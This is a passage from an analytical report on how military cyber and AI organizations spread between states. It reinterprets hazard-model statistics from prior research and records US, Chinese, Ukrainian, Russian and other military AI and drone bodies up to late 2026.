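| Active-duty personnel, logged | 0.892 | 10 percent more | 8.9 percent higher |
| | | Twice as many | 86 percent higher |
| Military spending per soldier, logged | 0.444 | 10 percent more | 4.3 percent higher |
| | | Twice as much | 36 percent higher |
| Index of national cyber resources | 1.196 | One unit higher | 3.3 times as high |
| Democracy, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 3.673 | 0.1 higher | 44 percent higher |

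The dissertation's text gives much smaller numbers. Blessing writes that 10 percent more personnel raises the hazard by 1.088 percent, but 1.088 is a hazard ratio, so the increase is close to 9 percent. He makes the same mistake with spending and cyber resources. Readers who rely on those percentages will wrongly conclude that personnel and spending hardly matter.

Blessing's simulation supports the larger numbers. He compared a military of about 750,000 personnel with one of about 40,000, both in highly democratic countries that spend heavily per soldier and equal in everything else. After ten simulated years, the large military had about a 50 percent chance of having created its first cyber force, and the small one had about a 5 percent chance. After fifteen years, the chances were over 95 percent for the large military and under 30 percent for the small one.

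The large military has 18.75 times as many people as the small one, and 18.75 to the power 0.892 is about 13.7. If a hazard 13.7 times as high gives the large military a 50 percent chance, the small one should have about a 5 percent chance, which matches the simulation. Under the interpretation in the text, the large military's hazard would be only 1.4 times as high, and the small one's chance would be about 39 percent.

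The contrast is extreme, because fewer than one military in ten has 750,000 people. A more ordinary comparison is between two states, one with a military twice the size of the other's. If the smaller has the base rate of 3.4 percent a year, the larger has about 6.3 percent, and their chances over ten years are 29 and 48 percent. The simulation also begins in 2000, so year ten is 2010, when the wave was only three years old. To apply the simulation to AI, an analyst would first have to decide which year in the history of AI corresponds to 2000.

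Blessing attributes the effect of size to bureaucracy. A large military has people and money to spare for an experiment, so it starts early. It also has more officers who want the new mission, which slows later development. The US Air Force tried to take the lead in cyber operations from 2005 and announced a major new command for them in 2006. Officers in the other services suspected a grab for resources, and the plan failed. Smaller militaries have fewer such fights. In Blessing's simulation they start later, but after about thirteen years with a cyber force they are more likely than large ones to have a unified command.

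In the model that pools all 89 moves, Blessing finds that larger militaries move faster up to a certain size, after which further growth slows them down. He doesn't give that size, but his coefficients put it at about 1.4 million personnel. Only a handful of militaries have ever been that large, so for nearly every state the pooled model also predicts that a bigger military moves faster.

The effect of democracy is the least trustworthy of the four. Moving from the bottom of the scale to the top would multiply the hazard by about 39, which is hard to believe. Democracies publish their defence plans, and Blessing's data miss some secret units, so some of this effect must come from openness. Kirisci and Haskologlu found no significant effect of democracy, but this is weak evidence against Blessing. Their data on military professionalism stop between 2005 and 2007, so their regressions can't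 cover the years when most states adopted.

Blessing also tried to measure diffusion directly. He scored each state on how far it had taken the branch, service and joint models, averaged the scores of all states with a cyber force, and calculated each state's distance from that average. In the early years, states farther from the average were more likely to create their first cyber force, but after roughly ten years the relationship reversed. He reads this as a sign of growing pressure to conform.

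That reading doesn't work for first adoption. A state without a cyber force scores zero on all three models, so in any given month every holdout is the same distance from the average, and the variable can't distinguish a holdout about to adopt from one that never will. The coefficient probably reflects the passage of time or the structure that an adopter had just chosen. The estimates for allies in other research are modest, but they are a better basis for adjusting a base rate.

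### Resources and cyberattacks

Blessing found that neither the number of wars a military was fighting nor their intensity had a clear effect. But his measures cover conventional conflict, and a government may care more about attacks on its own networks. Anthony Craig tested this in *Understanding the Proliferation of Cyber Capabilities*, using 95 countries that the Council on Foreign Relations lists as victims of cyber operations. By his count, 5 of them had a military unit for network operations in 2000, and 63 did in 2017.

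| In the previous three years, the country had | Yearly observations | New units | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suffered a recorded cyberattack | 194 | 19 | 9.8% |
| Suffered none | 1,041 | 32 | 3.1% |

Countries were about three times as likely to create a unit after an attack, but most new units did not follow one. If the attacks caused the whole difference, they would account for about 13 of the 51 new units, or a quarter.

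The attacks probably didn't cause all of the difference. Rich, well-connected countries attract more attacks, notice more of them, and would be likelier to create a unit anyway. Craig's comparison does not control for any of this. His sample leaves out every country that the Council does not list as a victim, which raises the yearly rate. But the 1,235 observations work out to exactly 13 for each of the 95 countries, so they seem to include years when a country already had its unit and could not create a first one, which would lower the rate.

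Craig's (2020) dissertation, *Capabilities and Conflict in the Cyber Domain*, analyzes resources and threats together for 194 states from 2000 to 2017. He concludes that a country's own skills and technology make adoption possible and that threats and rivalries provide the motive. The finding on resources agrees with Blessing, whose model includes an index of cyber resources that combines measures such as broadband connections, secure servers and patent applications.

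The evidence on rivalry is mixed. Kirisci and Haskologlu found that a state's odds of starting to build military cyber capacity were at least ten times as high when an adversary had already done so. An effect that large in such an early period probably rests on a handful of cases. Rivals had almost no effect on when states published national cybersecurity strategies, but these are civilian documents that threaten nobody, and states may respond more to an enemy when deciding whether to create a military unit.

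Craig also found that cyber capabilities were associated with more cyberattacks between rivals and did not deter them. Some of this is surely because hostile states both arm and attack, but it is still hard to argue that the spread of cyber forces eased tensions between rivals.

### Units without much capability

All of these rates measure the creation of organizations, which may have little power at first. The American task force of 1998, the country's first cyber force, worked out of trailers in a car park because its parent agency had no office space, and it had almost no authority to give orders. Its commander won the right to hear about planned cyberattacks, but the services kept redefining their plans to avoid briefing him.

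The Dutch Defence Cyber Command has a high rank but very little freedom to act. Since 2018 it has reported directly to the chief of defence, which makes it a unified command in Blessing's data. But Dutch law bars it from gathering intelligence in peacetime, a power that belongs to the military intelligence service, which has a separate chain of command. Attackers normally have to explore a network long before they damage it, so the command can do little to prepare for the wartime operations it exists to carry out, and its specialists get hardly any real practice. In the command's early years, the Netherlands never spent more than 25 million euros a year on developing it.

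Faesen, Klimburg and colleagues (2022) tried to measure this gap for 60 states in *Cyber Arms Watch*, a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a Dutch think tank. They scored each state from 0 to 5 on the offensive cyber capability it declares, and separately on the capability outsiders believe it has. A perceived score of 2 means outsiders think the state is still trying to obtain offensive tools, and a 3 means they think it can already cause some damage.

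In the results, 21 states officially declare that they have an offensive cyber capability. Outsiders rate 10 of them below 3, including Germany, the Netherlands, Italy and Spain, which all score 2. Germany has one of the very few separate cyber services in the world, yet its perceived score is the same as Lebanon's. Thailand, which had a cyber force before 2000, scores 1, for having obtained or used spyware. Only nine states score 4 or 5: the United States, Russia, China, Israel, Iran, North Korea, Britain, France and Australia. The first four and North Korea were also among the seven states with a cyber force in 2000.

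These scores are rough. Each state gets the score of its highest-ranked source, so a single document can raise it, and a force that mainly defends its own networks will look weak on a scale that measures attack capability. Ukraine scored 0 for perceived capability in May 2022, which is a reason for caution about the lower scores. The scores do broadly match Kerttunen's conclusion in *Military Cyber Capabilities in War and Society* that few countries can support combat operations with deployable cyber tools.

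Conversely, outsiders rate the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Syria at 3 or slightly above, but Blessing found no cyber forces there in 2018. The only countries in the Middle East and North Africa where Blessing found them were Israel, Iran and Turkey. The four years between the datasets may explain part of the gap. Another reason is that Blessing leaves out civilian intelligence agencies, which often do the hacking.

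The number of states conducting cyberattacks has grown faster than the number of cyber forces. At least 40 states were conducting cyberattacks by 2019, four times as many as in 2011, according to a Geneva Centre for Security Policy brief cited in Help Net Security's *Offensive cyber power is spreading fast and changing global security*. The number of cyber forces grew about two and a half times between 2010 and 2018. Some of the attacking states had no cyber force of the kind Blessing counts, and many of his 61 militaries were not attacking anyone. A state could likewise put its best AI targeting software in an intelligence service and never appear on a list of military AI organizations.

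## Recording which states have created military AI organizations

By December 2026 at least ten states had a standing military body for AI or unmanned systems. Most of these bodies are coordinating offices. No state has an AI service equal in rank to its army or navy, although the American president has promised one. The United States announced three new bodies within two weeks in the autumn of 2026, but none appears to have started work.

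### The American offices, 2017 to 2026

The American record starts with Project Maven, a small team that Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work created in April 2017 to apply image recognition to drone video from Iraq and Syria, because analysts could not keep up with it. Its first algorithms were in use in the Middle East by December. Because Maven was a project with one product, it makes more sense to date the first American AI office from June 2018, when the Pentagon created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to serve all the armed forces. The center's first director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, had run Maven. The Maven name has since passed to the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control platform that Palantir builds.

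The deputy secretary established the post of Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer in December 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The new office, which began work in 2022, absorbed the center, parts of the department's data organization, and the Defense Digital Service, a team of software engineers.

The office then lost rank when Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering on 14 August 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, 2025). The office promised faster adoption in its own notice, *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025). Shanahan was doubtful, and told Breaking Defense (2025) that the memo left out what would happen to the office's ties with the combatant commands, the headquarters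 that run American operations around the world. Michael Horowitz, by then a former Pentagon policy official, called the move a demotion but allowed that it might not matter much if the services were already adopting AI quickly on their own.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth placed the office in a larger group of research and innovation agencies under the same under secretary, Emil Michael. That group, described in the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem*, also includes DARPA, the Pentagon's long-range research agency.

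On 13 November 2026 the US Department of War renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). An executive order of 29 September had required federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order gives the new term the same legal definition as the old one, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), and the office's programmes continue. Four other departments have changed the titles of their chief AI officers to match.

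Under the coding rule, the 2025 move counts as a change but the 2026 renaming does not. Because of the renaming, a search for "artificial intelligence" in the titles of American offices will now miss the biggest one.

Staffing has also become harder to record. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website lists only two officials, its head, Cameron Stanley, and his principal deputy. The Pentagon would not confirm who runs Maven, and an anonymous source told Vincent that several senior posts were empty. The contrast analysts usually draw between an open United States and a closed China is weaker than it was a year ago.

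### The AI Force

On 19 September 2026 President Donald Trump wrote on social media, "I am forming the AI Force, much like I did [the] Space Force". He said it would look out for the "bad" side of AI and that he would also appoint an AI czar, according to ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026). According to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form ‘AI Force’* (2026), the White House did not immediately tell the Washington Post whether the body would be military or civilian. Three days later, Graham (2026), in *Trump wants an ‘AI Force.’ What would that actually look like?*, still found few details of its mission, authority or place in the government.

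Others filled in the missing details with what they wanted, and Klippenstein (2026) collected some of their guesses in *Trump Announces New “AI Force”*. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies saw the force as a way to build AI expertise across the Pentagon and the rest of the government. Congressman Rich McCormick praised an "AI Force Czar", which sounds like a civilian official. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, wanted somebody in the White House to coordinate the agencies. Klippenstein expects the military to get the job because it usually wins when large sums and national security are involved.

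He may be right about who wins, but he dismisses the legal obstacle too quickly. A new branch of the armed forces needs an act of Congress. Trump ordered the creation of the Space Force in June 2018, and Congress did not establish it until December 2019, even though it had a detailed plan to work from. The AI Force has no public plan, and no law creating it appears to have passed by early December 2026. The executive order that Trump signed ten days after his post is about what to call AI.

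Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology, told the news site Defense One that the Space Force works because Congress can give it a doctrine, a budget and a personnel system, and that AI has no equivalent. This isn't quite convincing, since Congress could give an AI service all three. A better objection to an AI service is that every service will use AI in its own equipment, whereas the Space Force has satellites to operate. Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity lends some support to this objection, since a separate service for electricity would make little sense.

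The campaign for an American cyber service suggests how hard this rung is to reach. An independent commission published a detailed design for a Cyber Force of 33,000 people, 20,000 of them on active duty, that would cost up to $11 billion to create. The Senate's defence bill left it out, The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported. Senator Mike Rounds, who chairs the Armed Services cyber subcommittee, said the time might not be right, partly because AI is changing the work. If AI is a reason to delay a service that already has a detailed design, it is unlikely to speed the creation of a service that has none.

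The AI Force therefore gets one entry, an announcement dated 19 September 2026, and no rung.

### The commands for autonomous warfare

The Autonomous Warfare Command is further along. On 29 April 2026 Hegseth told a House committee that the Pentagon would soon announce a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, MeriTalk reported. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 for a defence bill that would permit, but not require, a full combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. On 30 September Hegseth announced a full combatant command, one level above the one he had described in April, though no office had yet opened. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command.

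The Pentagon intends to launch the command by October 2027. Weeks (2026), in *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, writes that this needs the approval of Congress, but a bare headquarters could probably open without a vote, because Title 10 of the US Code lets the president establish a combatant command and notify Congress within 60 days. The Senate committee's version, however, would have special testing powers and limited powers to buy equipment (DefenseScoop, 2026), which Congress would have to grant.

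Congress also controls the money. The Pentagon asked for nearly $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which took over Replicator's work in 2025. Most of that would come from a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had not passed the bill when *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported the request. The regular House spending bill offers the group $1 billion, according to the House Appropriations Committee. In late October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the command's start-up money also depended on a reconciliation bill that might not pass.

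For now, Project Agincourt is responsible for the work. It is a planning organization under the official who already manages the Pentagon's unmanned systems. It has a head and a task, but it stays in the notes under the coding rule because the command is supposed to replace it. Myers and Tucker (2026) report in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth also said each service would set up its own component command.

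Within a day, on 1 October, the Army's acting secretary, Adam Telle, signed a memo directing the vice chief of staff to establish an Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. It also directs the Army's head of acquisition to put one office in charge of buying the Army's priority autonomous systems. The memo does not itself create the command, and Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, notes that it does not name a commander. The command may turn out to be the Army's component of the new joint command. It may instead be mainly a development and buying organization, which would put it on the lowest rung despite its title.

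The United States already has one small working military AI unit, Task Force 59, which the Navy set up in Bahrain in September 2021 to bring unmanned vessels and AI into its patrols of the Gulf. The unit has had no announced end date, so it counts as a subordinated operational command.

| American body | Rung | Announced | Legally established | Staffed | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Coordinating office | June 2018 | June 2018 | 2018 | 2019, until 2022 |
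| Chief Digital and AI Office, now Super Intelligence Office | Coordinating office | December 2021 | December 2021 | 2022 | 2022 |
| Task Force 59 | Operational command, small | September 2021 | September 2021 | 2021 | 2021 |
| AI Force | None yet | September 2026 | | | |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Would be an operational command | September 2026 | | | Target: October 2027 |
| Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command | Unclear | October 2026 | | | |

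The record lists two US organizations, an office and a naval task force, both of which existed by 2022. It omits the new service and new unified command announced in 2026 because it does not count announcements alone.

### China's Strategic Support Force and what replaced it

China's Strategic Support Force often comes up in discussions of military AI, but it should not be counted as a military AI organization. The Chinese military founded it on 31 December 2015, combining its space, cyber and electronic warfare units with some of its psychological warfare work. AI would have been useful for all of these, and the force surely used some, but AI was never its main task. An analyst who counted it would wrongly record China as the first country to adopt a military AI organization, in 2015, and the first to abandon one, in 2024.

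China dissolved the Strategic Support Force on 19 April 2024, after a little over eight years. Three smaller forces took over its work. The Aerospace Force runs military space operations, the Cyberspace Force commands the cyber troops, and the Information Support Force runs the networks and data systems that connect the rest of the military. All three answer directly to the Central Military Commission, the party body through which Xi Jinping commands the armed forces, and rank below the army, navy, air force and rocket force.

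Beijing has said little about its reasons. Most outside analysts think the old force had become an extra layer between the commission and units that had little to do with one another. Distrust may also have played a part, since its commander, Ju Qiansheng, had dropped out of public view in 2023 during a wider purge of senior officers. Any government that had copied the 2015 design would have been left with a structure that China had abandoned.

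The Information Support Force is the one most worth watching, because it manages the data and networks that AI systems depend on. But AI is not its main task, so it does not count as an AI organization. The best candidates for that label are two centres in Beijing, one for AI and one for unmanned systems, which the Academy of Military Sciences set up around 2018. They do research for the military and command no units, so they go on the lowest rung, with low confidence. China may well have undisclosed operational AI units, so its entry above that rung should be "unknown".

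### Ukraine, Russia and copying an enemy

Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces are the clearest case of a state creating a new kind of military organization and an enemy then doing the same. President Volodymyr Zelensky ordered their creation on 6 February 2024, and by 11 June, about four months later, they had a commander and had been formally launched. Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, announced plans for an equivalent force on 16 December 2024, and in November 2025 one of its senior officers said publicly that it existed.

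| Step | Ukraine | Russia | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | February 2024 | December 2024 | 10 months |
| Established | June 2024 | By November 2025 | Up to 17 months |
| Time from announcement to establishment | 4 months | Up to 11 months | |

The order of events fits copying, and so does the name, which is nearly identical in the two languages. Russia could also observe the Ukrainian organization every day, because its own troops were under attack from it. But both armies were fighting the same war with much the same drones, and both had scattered drone teams that bought their own equipment and trained in their own way. The two general staffs could therefore have arrived at a central drone force independently. Russia had also taken a step toward such a force before announcing it. In August 2024 its defence ministry created Rubicon, a drone centre that later specialized in hunting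 Ukrainian drone crews and supply vehicles.

Both explanations are probably true, with the war creating the demand and Ukraine's example determining the form. A forecaster asking whether an enemy will follow does not need to separate them completely, because in this case the enemy followed within two years in each respect.

Ukraine has also copied Russia. Russia was the first to use large numbers of drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming, and Ukraine was fielding its own within about a year. An analyst who recorded only organizations would see Russia learning from Ukraine but miss this case of Ukraine learning from Russia.

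The Ukrainian and Russian forces both count as very large operational commands, not as separate services, the highest category. English-language reports usually call them separate services, but Ukrainian law places Ukraine's force beside the special operations forces and the territorial defence, a step below the army, navy and air force, and Russia classes its own as an arm of the military. The count of cyber services classified China's Cyberspace Force in the same way, so consistency requires it here.

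They are also primarily drone forces. People still steer most of the drones, but AI guidance for the final stretch of flight is spreading quickly, so Ukraine's force may count as an AI organization within a year or two. The force clearly exists in more than name. Its commander, Robert Brovdi, says it has about 2 percent of the military's personnel and accounts for about a third of the Russian targets hit, though commanders tend to overstate such figures.

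### The other adopters

Governments announced most of the bodies in the next table, so it is easier to confirm that they exist than what they do. The dates mark when each body began work, as far as the public record shows.

| State | Body | Code | Began work | Confidence and doubts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Defence AI Council and Defence AI Project Agency | Coordinating office | 2019 | High that they exist; little is public about results |
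| Britain | Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre | Coordinating office | 2022 | High; the government announced it in 2020 |
| France | Ministerial Agency for Defence AI | Coordinating office | May 2024 | High |
| South Korea | Defense AI Center | Coordinating office, borderline | April 2024 | Sits in a state research agency, outside the chain of command |
| South Korea | Drone Operations Command | Operational command, unmanned | September 2023 | High for its founding; its future is in doubt |
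| Israel | AI and Autonomy Administration | Coordinating office | January 2025 | High; units that use AI in combat are older |
| Poland | Inspectorate of Unmanned Weapon Systems | Coordinating office, unmanned | January 2025 | Medium; its authority over units is unclear |
| Singapore | Digital and Intelligence Service | Not counted | 2022 | A real service, but mainly for intelligence and cyber defence |
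| Turkey | None confirmed | Unknown | | Large drone industry; no clear AI body in the armed forces |

DAIC stands for both the Indian council and the British centre, so a careless search will merge the two.

France may soon have a second entry. Military AI reported in November 2026 that France plans to open an international military AI centre despite a freeze at NATO. The centre counts only as an announcement until it opens.

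South Korea's drone command shows that these bodies can lose support quickly. Seoul created it nine months after North Korean drones flew into the South's airspace in December 2022, one of them close to the presidential office. Prosecutors later accused President Yoon Suk Yeol of using drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024 to provoke the North and create a pretext for martial law. In January 2026 an advisory panel to the defence ministry recommended abolishing the command. None of the cyber forces in Blessing's data had disappeared, but few had been caught up in an attempt to suspend democracy. If Seoul does abolish the command, the South Korean entry should keep its founding date and gain an end date.

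The record is also a poor guide to which states use AI in combat, as Israel and Turkey show. The Israeli military was already describing its 2021 campaign in Gaza as an AI war, and its software was proposing large numbers of targets there in 2023, but its defence ministry opened an AI administration only in 2025. The list therefore makes Israel look like a late follower of France. Turkey has no confirmed entry, although UN experts reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 attack drones had pursued retreating fighters in Libya, possibly without an operator in control. A forecast built from this record will predict the creation of offices reasonably well, but it should not be used to predict who will use AI in combat.

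### Who led and who followed

The United States created its military AI office in 2018, followed by India in 2019, Britain in 2022, France and South Korea in 2024 and Israel in 2025. Britain seems likely to have taken the idea from the United States, since it is a close ally, its forces work with American ones constantly, and its centre does much the same job as the American one did. The order alone does not show that the other countries did the same.

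India's dates don't fit so well. Its defence ministry set up an AI task force in February 2018, under the chairman of the Tata business group, and received the final report on 30 June, three days after the Pentagon signed the memo creating its joint center. The task force could have taken the general idea from Maven, but it could not have copied the center. Both governments were probably responding to the same advances in image recognition, and perhaps to China's national AI plan of July 2017.

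The adopters of 2024 and 2025 present the same difficulty. France, South Korea and Israel all acted after ChatGPT came out in late 2022, when nearly every government was writing some kind of AI policy. Their founding documents might contain evidence of copying, such as a mention of an official's visit to the American office or the use of its odd job titles.

The order is different for commands. The United States was early with a small unit, Task Force 59, but South Korea, Ukraine and Russia all created national-level drone commands before it did. If the Autonomous Warfare Command opens on schedule, it will be fourth at best. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that Hegseth said the war between Russia and Ukraine had made the need for the command clear, and that its other stated purpose is to get round a slow buying system. The first reason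 suggests that the United States was learning from another country's war. Official justifications are weak evidence, but this one fits the dates, and it is awkward for a defence secretary to admit that a much poorer country acted first.

The leading military power led on the easiest step of adoption but is following on the next. This is roughly what adoption-capacity theory predicts when an innovation demands organizational change. The pattern gives the theory only limited support, though, because Ukraine had reason enough to build a drone force however flexible its army was. It was fighting for its survival and short of artillery shells and soldiers.

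### How China and Russia have reacted

Neither Beijing nor Moscow appears to have responded officially to the American announcements, and there is little press coverage. A day after Trump's post, the Chinese portal China.com ran an article titled *特朗普称将组建AI部队* ("Trump says he will form an AI force"). It presents the announcement as part of the American military's faster turn to AI, but notes that the force has no legislation, funding or published size. It concludes that the force is in fact a White House body for coordinating the AI industry, with little direct connection to the military. The article is one of the more sober readings of the announcement, and it offers no evidence that China is creating a rival force.

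A second article on the same portal, *特朗普政府拟组建AI国家队有何意图* (2026), discusses the Trump administration's intentions but does not establish whether the force will be a military body, an agency or a coordinating mechanism. It is dated 16 November but appears to reprint a piece from 22 September, so it is not evidence of continuing Chinese interest. The portal is a commercial site, and its articles do not represent the Chinese military's position.

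The Russian state news agency Sputnik covered the renaming of the Pentagon's AI office the day it happened. Its article, *Pentagon Renames AI Unit to Super Intelligence Office* (2026), fairly treated the renaming as a change of terminology.

The silence proves little so far, because the announcements were less than three months old in early December. Russia took ten months to answer Ukraine's announcement, even though the two were at war. At that pace, China would answer the Autonomous Warfare Command in about August 2027, two months before the American command is due to open. China will probably take longer, because it is not at war with the United States and has just finished one reorganization. It may well not announce anything.

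## Checking whether doctrine spreads with organizations

If China creates its own command in response to the American announcements, an analyst still won't know how that command would fight. A state can acquire the outward form of an innovation without the skill to use it, as Brazil did with its dreadnoughts. It can also adopt a rival's way of fighting in its existing units, a change that wouldn't appear in a list of new organizations.

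The best precedent is the spread of American network-centric warfare to Europe. Like military AI, it concerned software, data and speed, and it began long enough ago for the results to be fairly clear.

### What Europe kept of network-centric warfare

Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out the idea of network-centric warfare in 1998 in the US Naval Institute's magazine, *Proceedings*. A military connects its sensors, commanders and weapons so that everybody sees the same picture. Units can then coordinate among themselves without waiting for orders, which Cebrowski and Garstka called self-synchronization, and so act faster than the enemy.

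European governments adopted the vocabulary within a few years. Britain had "network enabled capability" by 2003, Germany had *vernetzte Operationsführung* (networked operations), and Sweden, then outside NATO, planned a "network-based defence". The British preferred "enabled" to "centric" because they wanted networks to support their commanders and could not afford to rebuild the force around networks.

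| Part of the American idea | What happened in Europe |
|---|---|
| Shared networks and data | Adopted slowly. The real push came from Afghanistan, where NATO ran a common network from 2010 |
| New families of networked vehicles | Trimmed. Britain cut back its planned fleet heavily; France persisted and received its first vehicles in 2019 |
| Self-synchronization | Mostly an aspiration. Armies kept their existing ideas about delegation |
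| Effects-based operations, a related method that plans backwards from the desired change in the enemy's behaviour | Adopted by NATO in 2006, then gradually dropped as a label |

Money explains much of the trimming, but the last row has another explanation, which is that an ally can end up with a doctrine its inventor has abandoned. In 2008 General James Mattis, who then ran the US command responsible for joint concepts, told his staff to stop using effects-based operations and to stop exporting them. NATO had endorsed its own version two years earlier. The Pentagon also cancelled its flagship networked vehicle programme in 2009, while European armies were still planning similar ones.

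The United States did not fully practise the doctrine either. Its pilots in Afghanistan had far better networks than its pilots had in Iraq a decade earlier, yet they waited much longer for permission to fire. Networks that give junior officers access to senior commanders' information also let those commanders monitor them.

### The American texts

Most American documents on military AI are strategy and policy, not doctrine, but analysts have to use them because few manuals on AI-enabled combat exist.

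In his AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth treats military AI as a race (Department of War, 2026). He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what people intend. The centrepiece is seven "pace-setting projects", each with a single accountable leader and six months to show users something that works. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting. Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles, and Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons within hours. The other four cover simulation, deterrence, office work and access to AI models for three million staff.

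Every service and command had 30 days to name at least three projects that would follow these. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* treats this forced replication as central to the strategy, because the Pentagon has usually failed at adopting inventions rather than making them. Hegseth also wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and gave offices that refused a request for data seven days to justify the refusal.

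A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement that does not come from a statute. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is not a statute, and Hegseth's list of barriers includes testing and certification. On a literal reading, the board could therefore waive parts of the directive's process, though no public report suggests that it has. A Senate panel has approved draft rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If those rules became law, the board could not waive them. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

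The directive dates from 2012 and was last revised in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* repeats.

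The directive requires a senior review of any proposed autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption. It does not require a human to approve each strike, though many people believe it does. The phrase "human in the loop" never appears in it, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out about the 2012 version. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense reported no major new limits.

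*National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no updated version appears to be public.

The update to the Pentagon's definitions of autonomous weapons could change how American policy compares with other countries', even if no weapons change. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande want the definition to cover both drones and the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tightening the existing terms, which people already use interchangeably. If the Pentagon adopts the broader definition, American policy will look stricter than other countries' policies.

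American practice also departs from American documents. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's plan for responsible AI. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were unfinished in April. The responsible office had filled three of its ten posts. The auditors also surveyed ten officials who were building AI tools for jobs such as identifying targets. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the projects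 were at an early stage. Still, the result is not very surprising, because the tenets come from a memo and not a binding instruction.

### China's "intelligentized" warfare

Chinese military writers describe modernization in three overlapping phases: mechanization, then "informatization" (networks and computers), then "intelligentization" (AI). Intelligentization became an official goal in 2020. China's 2019 defence white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon", so at that point it was more a prediction about war than instructions for fighting one.

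Multi-domain precision warfare is more specific. The Pentagon's 2022 report to Congress on the Chinese military described it as a core concept that emerged in 2021. Under it, Chinese forces would use a network with big data and AI to find weak points in how American forces operate and strike them from several domains at once, such as air, sea and cyberspace.

The timing and name of the Chinese concept both suggest a response to the United States, since the US Army published its concept of multi-domain operations in December 2018. But long before then, Chinese strategists who had studied the American campaigns against Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999 were writing about war as a contest between whole systems. The US Army's concept was itself a response to Chinese and Russian missiles and air defences. The two sides have been reacting to each other for so long that there is no good answer to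 who started it. The question is even harder to settle because the best-known English description of the Chinese concept comes from the Pentagon, which has an interest in presenting China as preparing to fight the United States.

So far, the January strategy has fewer parallels in China. The Foreign Policy Research Institute finds no single Chinese counterpart to the pace-setting projects, though state-directed projects, competitions and procurement serve a similar purpose. Chinese scholars follow American policy closely. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) analyzed the June memorandum within 19 days. Copying requires such attention, but attention alone is not evidence of copying.

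In *Algorithmic Bipolarity*, Şahin (2026) argues that the US and Chinese militaries want much the same things: data combined across domains, sensors linked to weapons, and faster command. But they organize the work differently. The United States relies on a loose network of companies, universities and agencies, while China's party-state coordinates from the centre. This seems broadly right, but the contrast is narrowing because Washington is using contracts to get some of the control over suppliers that Beijing has through law. Hegseth's strategy requires AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the June memorandum seeks to ensure that no company can switch off a system the military depends on.

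### NATO's principles and Ukraine's practice

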